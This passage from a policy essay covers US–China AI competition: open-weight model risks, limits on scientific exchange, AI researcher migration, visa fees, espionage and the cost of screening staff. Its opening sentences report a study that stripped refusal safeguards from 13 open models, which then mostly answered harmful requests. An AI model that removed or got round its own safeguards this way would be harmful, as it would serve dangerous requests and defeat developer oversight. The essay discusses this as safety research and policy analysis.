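The method worked on 13 open models, which mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and did about as well as before on other tasks. The paper is safety research because it explains how a safeguard works and why it is weak, but it also includes a way to remove it.

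Developers may do better by leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for some small models. The filtering withstood retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a question, and filtering out knowledge of hacking would make a model worse at programming.

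A developer can't recall an open-weight model after finding a problem with it. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. The licence on later versions banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted an early Llama into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta replied that one outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Meta was probably right about ChatBIT, but the same defence wouldn't work for a frontier model.

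An American open model helps a rival little if equally good Chinese ones are already free. Before releasing its open models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that the result was less capable than its closed model o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. OpenAI was judging its own product, but comparing a new model with those already available is a sensible test. Democracies could supply good open models without giving away much of their lead if they published only up to the level that others had already reached. Those who want American models to become the world's standard may find this too cautious, though Lambert and Brand's figures suggest that people would use such models.

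The rule depends on what Chinese laboratories release, so the level that counts as safe would rise with every new Kimi or GLM model. American authorities can't stop those releases, and even restricting the models' use at home is difficult. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a humorous Chinese essay by FuneralAI, says that after Kimi K3 appeared, Washington planned to limit American companies' deployment of open models, and that more than 270 firms and groups, including Nvidia and Microsoft, objected. The plan had not led to any limits when the essay was published. FuneralAI doubts that so many companies would have defended K3 if it had been closed.

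### Limits on scientific exchange

Restrictions can also apply to researchers. The United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024 but limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader restriction that would ban Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions.

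Such limits quickly provoked a response when NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, included them in its handbook for authors on 23 March 2026. The handbook said that American law prevented the conference from accepting papers from sanctioned institutions, and linked to a Treasury search tool that covered a broad set of them. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) lists Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among the Chinese institutions under various American sanctions.

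Within four days, the China Computer Federation had called for a boycott. China's largest federation of scientists said it would stop paying for researchers to attend and would stop counting their NeurIPS papers in evaluations, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. The Transmitter (2026) reports that the foundation that runs the conference blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected rule covers only a narrower Treasury list, and NeurIPS (2026) says this matches its past practice and that of other conferences.

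The wider ban would have done little to protect an American lead. NeurIPS puts its papers online for anyone to read, so Huawei's engineers would have learned as much as before, while Western researchers would have seen less of Huawei's work.

Broader restrictions seem to reduce research output in both the United States and China. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research, began to investigate scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 American scientists and found that those who had worked with scientists in China became less productive than those who had worked with scientists in other countries. The Justice Department's China Initiative also began in 2018. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that the average quality of publications then fell among Chinese researchers who had previously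 worked with Americans, especially the most productive.

A supporter of restrictions could count the second result as a success, since it suggests that China loses something when cooperation stops. But the Americans lost something too, and neither study was about frontier AI. Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues (2024) compared similar papers on AI in general and found that American and Chinese researchers' work has more impact when they collaborate than when either group works without the other. Joint papers are fairly rare, and better researchers may be more likely to write them, so the comparison probably overstates what cooperation adds.

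Democracies have the most reason to continue exchanging safety research, because an AI that escapes control in Shenzhen could harm people in Chicago. A ban on working with named institutions stops safety research along with everything else. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest instead judging projects by whether their subject could advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information. They think the most suitable subjects for rivals to work on together are shared safety protocols and ways to verify compliance with agreements. Research that requires access to a company's best model is riskier, because a visitor who can study the model closely may learn how to build it.

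## Where AI researchers come from and where they work

Much of the American AI workforce comes from abroad, and more of it comes from China than from any other foreign country. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found that this share had risen by four percentage points by 2025, which would bring it to about 42%. Carnegie's other figures imply that only about a third of the researchers working in the United States took their first degree there.

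VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese summary of an analysis by The Economist, gives a lower figure of about 35% for the Chinese share at American institutions. It adds that half the staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were Chinese, and that about 15% of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from China. On any of these figures, the American lead depends partly on people educated in an autocracy.

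### Countries and people

Preferring that democracies build frontier AI is different from preferring that people from democracies build it. Anthropic holds the first view and disclaims the second, writing that it respects China's AI researchers and has no wish to undermine "the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people". The first view is also a reason for an American laboratory to hire a gifted engineer from Hangzhou, who might otherwise work for a Chinese one.

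In practice, policies aimed at a country tend to become policies aimed at its citizens. Officials want to keep technology from the Chinese government but can't tell who might pass it on, so they go by nationality, much as Anthropic uses ownership to judge which companies Beijing controls. In 2020, Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that help the Chinese armed forces acquire civilian technology. In March 2025, Riley Moore, a Republican congressman, proposed ending student visas for all Chinese citizens. That May, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said he would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party, which has about 100 million members. But in August, Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome.

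Even a company's statements about a country can drive researchers away. In October 2025, a researcher named Yao Shunyu said Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is also American-owned, so the United States lost nothing in this case.

### Three counts at one conference

The longest-running data come from NeurIPS, an AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, took random samples of researchers whose papers the conference had accepted in 2019 and 2022. It recorded where they had studied and worked, and treated the country of their first degree as their country of origin. Carnegie has since applied the same definitions to a much larger sample from 2025.

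| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The ranges for 2022 reflect slightly different numbers in two Carnegie publications. The differences are well within the seven-percentage-point margin of error in MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. But the trend is much too large to be a sampling error. In 2019 the United States employed five times as many of these authors as China did, and China now employs more than the United States.

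This doesn't mean that researchers are leaving the United States in large numbers. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of authors working in the United States probably rose by about half, while the number in China roughly tripled. The share of researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

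The counts are an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Many of the authors are students or academics who will never train a large model, and the leading American companies keep much of their best work secret. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University was in 2025, perhaps partly because Google now publishes less.

Carnegie also reports 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio leaves out people who return. Yang Zhilin, for example, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and returned to China to found Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. In Carnegie's data, he would count as a Chinese graduate working in China, the same as someone who never left.

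### Who stayed in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) measures how many researchers leave America by following the 100 Chinese-educated authors in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

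The result is reassuring for the United States because those six years included the pandemic, visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. Even allowing for chance in such a small sample, about four in five probably stayed. But the average is a poor guide to whether the most influential people stayed. Yang was one of the ten who left, and losing him may have mattered more than keeping several of those who stayed.

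The same data don't count people who never came to the United States. About half of Tsinghua's engineers applied to American institutions before 2020, but by 2026 only 20% did, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026), a Greek report.

### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses career records for 201 of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of these 201, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

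Their update for the Hoover Institution in June 2026 added two more papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. The share with entirely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of the 271 with known records. But only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had such careers.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them. Their sample can't support this, because it includes only people who had worked on papers for a Chinese company and so leaves out most of the Chinese researchers who trained in the United States and stayed.

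The paper's source database also seems to confuse people with the same name. It lists some of DeepSeek's authors as working at a children's hospital in Boston or for a drug company. The paper shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although press profiles describe a career spent in China. Such errors would mostly add foreign ties that don't exist, so the true share of authors who never left China may be higher than 55%. China therefore seems able to staff a leading laboratory mainly with its own graduates, and limits on American visas would do little to stop it from doing so.

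### Returns in 2026

Recruiters told InfoCom's sources that more than 30 senior researchers had moved from the United States to China in the 12 months to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten the year before. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes a Beijing headhunter who booked a flight to California as soon as Meta announced it would lay off 10% of its staff. Some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries, which buy more in China. Recent recruits include Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent and is not the Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic.

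Recruiters profit from the impression that everyone is moving, and 30 people is few compared with the thousands of Chinese-educated researchers in the United States. But the 30 are senior, and their number seems to have at least tripled in a year. The Economist's analysis also found that the share of Chinese researchers who return after going abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* describes the movement as selective. One engineer left Apple to make smart glasses in Shenzhen because the factories and suppliers were there, but said he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI.

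### American visas and the China Initiative

Most foreign engineers whom American companies hire start on an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled work. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people who would get their visas at a consulate abroad. A company could usually avoid the fee by hiring a foreign student who was finishing a doctorate at an American university, so it mainly discouraged recruitment from overseas. The fee was small for Meta, which had offered some researchers $100 million, but it might well lead a start-up or university not to hire from abroad.

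Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, holding that it was a tax, which the president had no power to impose. In July, an appeals court declined to reinstate it during the government's appeal, according to the National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). A third judge, in California, ruled against the fee on 30 September, and the government appealed on 9 October.

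Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* reports that in August the administration proposed another fee, in case it loses in court, of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B limit. This would apparently include graduates already in the country, who matter much more to AI companies. Citing an investigation, the administration has also stopped eight companies, including Microsoft, from taking the usual first step towards permanent residence for their foreign staff.

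Suspicion can also drive people out. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but in many cases prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

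A Stanford brief reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Initiative began. *Coming Home*, by ICAS, a Washington think tank with Chinese funding, puts annual departures across all fields at about 900 in 2010, 1,400 in 2015 and 2,621 in 2021. The share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%. But departures were growing by about 9% a year before 2015, and at that rate they would have reached about 2,400 by 2021 without the Initiative. The Initiative may therefore have increased departures by much less than 75%, although the pandemic probably prevented some departures.

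The Initiative frightened people. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving. If Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers are typical, far fewer actually left, at least in AI. Visa restrictions can also lead the country to lose researchers it did not exclude. Zhang Kai, who studies the insides of cells, gave up a professorship at Yale for a Chinese university this year, and mentioned a doctoral student of his whom the first Trump administration had kept out of the country.

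### Chinese recruitment and travel limits

China is trying to attract foreigners too. Its K visa, introduced in October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer, and the government offers large research grants. The results are poor so far, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Carnegie's percentages imply that about 96% of the NeurIPS authors working in China earned their first degree there.

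The Chinese government also makes it harder for its people to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Newer rules let the government impose exit bans lasting months or years on Chinese citizens who break export controls in ways that threaten the country's technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

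These limits may keep some researchers in China, but they also give those abroad a reason not to return. A researcher with a job and a child at school in California might accept a two-year post in Beijing, but not if she might be unable to leave afterwards.

### Theft, and sending talent to a rival

The first argument for restricting who works at American laboratories is the risk of theft. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. An employee who stole a model's weights could do far more damage, because their new employer could run the model immediately.

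An honest employee could also become a risk later. Chinese security services can pressure someone whose parents live in China, and no interview can rule this out in advance. This is the best argument for considering a person's ties to China and not just their character.

But a background check might not have stopped Ding. Google hired him in 2019, and he began copying files three years later. Software that blocked or flagged the copying would have been more likely to stop him. Screening by nationality would also miss thieves from other countries. In 2020, Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project before he went to work for Uber.

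The opposing argument is that people whom America turns away take their skills to its rival. The classic case is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, American officials accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its ballistic missile program.

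Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that closing off educational exchange weakens the American supply of talent more than it harms China. Anthropic's own account of the competition, in which Chinese laboratories already have world-class researchers but lack chips, supports this argument. If that account is right, one more researcher would add less in China than in America, where there is far more computing power for experiments, so the United States would lose more by excluding that researcher than China would gain.

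The shortage of compute that makes Chinese researchers less productive at home also makes stealing techniques more rewarding, because a technique that saves compute is especially valuable to a laboratory that is short of it.

Michael McFaul, a political scientist at Stanford and former ambassador to Russia, proposes a narrower restriction. He would bar Chinese military and intelligence officers from studying in the United States and end research collaboration that helps the Chinese armed forces, but keep some contact between AI researchers. His proposal targets the people most likely to pass on secrets, but intelligence officers would probably conceal their jobs when applying for visas.

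### When screening costs more than it protects

Suppose that American laboratories employ 2,400 researchers, 1,000 of them from China, and that five of those 1,000 would steal something valuable. A background check identifies four of the five but also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 995, or about 50 people. Only four of the roughly 54 people rejected would have stolen anything. Suppose also that losing an honest researcher costs the United States $10 million.

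| Policy | Thefts prevented | Honest researchers lost | Pays off if each theft would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all 1,000 | 5 | 995 | $2 billion |
| Screen the 1,000 | 4 | 50 | $125 million |
| Screen them, and 2% of those cleared leave because they feel suspected | 4 | 69 | $173 million |
| Restrict copying by all 2,400, which wastes 1% of their time | 4 | Equivalent of 24 | $60 million |

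All these numbers are invented, but they show how the decision depends on the value of what is stolen. A leading training run cost about $500 million in 2025. If stolen weights cost their owner that much, screening is worthwhile but excluding everyone is not. If the thief takes only design documents worth $50 million, none of the policies pays off.

By 2028, a leading training run may cost $6.6 billion, well above the $2 billion in the first row. Even then, exclusion would be a bad choice if screening were available, because it would prevent just one more theft than screening and lose another 945 honest researchers, at a cost of about $9.5 billion.

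Screening also does badly when thieves are rare. If only one of the 1,000 would steal, each theft would have to cost about $625 million for screening to pay off, because it would still reject 50 honest people. Nobody knows the real rate, since prosecutions cover only thieves who were caught.

The example leaves out what rejected researchers do next. If they all went to Chinese laboratories and helped China as much as their loss hurt America, the first three thresholds would double. The fourth would stay the same, since restrictions on copying don't send anyone away. These restrictions would also stop thieves among the other 1,400 employees, so laboratories should probably start with them and reserve intensive screening for the few people who can access the weights.

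### Whether researchers move towards democracies

By Carnegie's count, 2,145 more of the sampled researchers work in the United States than took their first degree there, while 1,729 fewer work in China than took theirs there. These figures cover moves over whole careers, so some of the researchers moved long ago. They still show that the United States has gained many researchers through migration and that China has paid to educate many people who work elsewhere.

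It is less clear that democracy attracts them. Europe has many of the world's strongest democracies but keeps only 60% of its graduates, compared with 69% for China and 89% for the United States. Singapore, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, now has two universities among the top 20 institutions. Researchers seem to go where they find high pay, good colleagues and plenty of chips. Political freedom probably helps, especially for people who want to raise a family abroad, but these data can't separate its effect from that of the other factors. Some of the researchers the United States gains come from Europe and India, so their move adds nothing to a coalition of democracies as a whole.

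The United States could lose its advantage without a mass departure, because China educates more than half of these researchers and new graduates can stay there. The Economist projects that twice as many AI experts could work in China as in the United States by 2028 if recent trends continue. Higher American visa fees would speed this up. So would a better supply of chips in China, which would remove one of the main reasons to work in California. Chip controls may therefore help the United States keep its researchers as well as its lead in compute.

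Other democracies could reduce the damage from American restrictions. A researcher who can't get into the United States might go to Toronto, London or Seoul instead of Beijing, if those cities had the jobs and the computing power. South Korea already keeps 77% of its graduates, and its technical university KAIST has risen to third among the institutions that produce top AI researchers.
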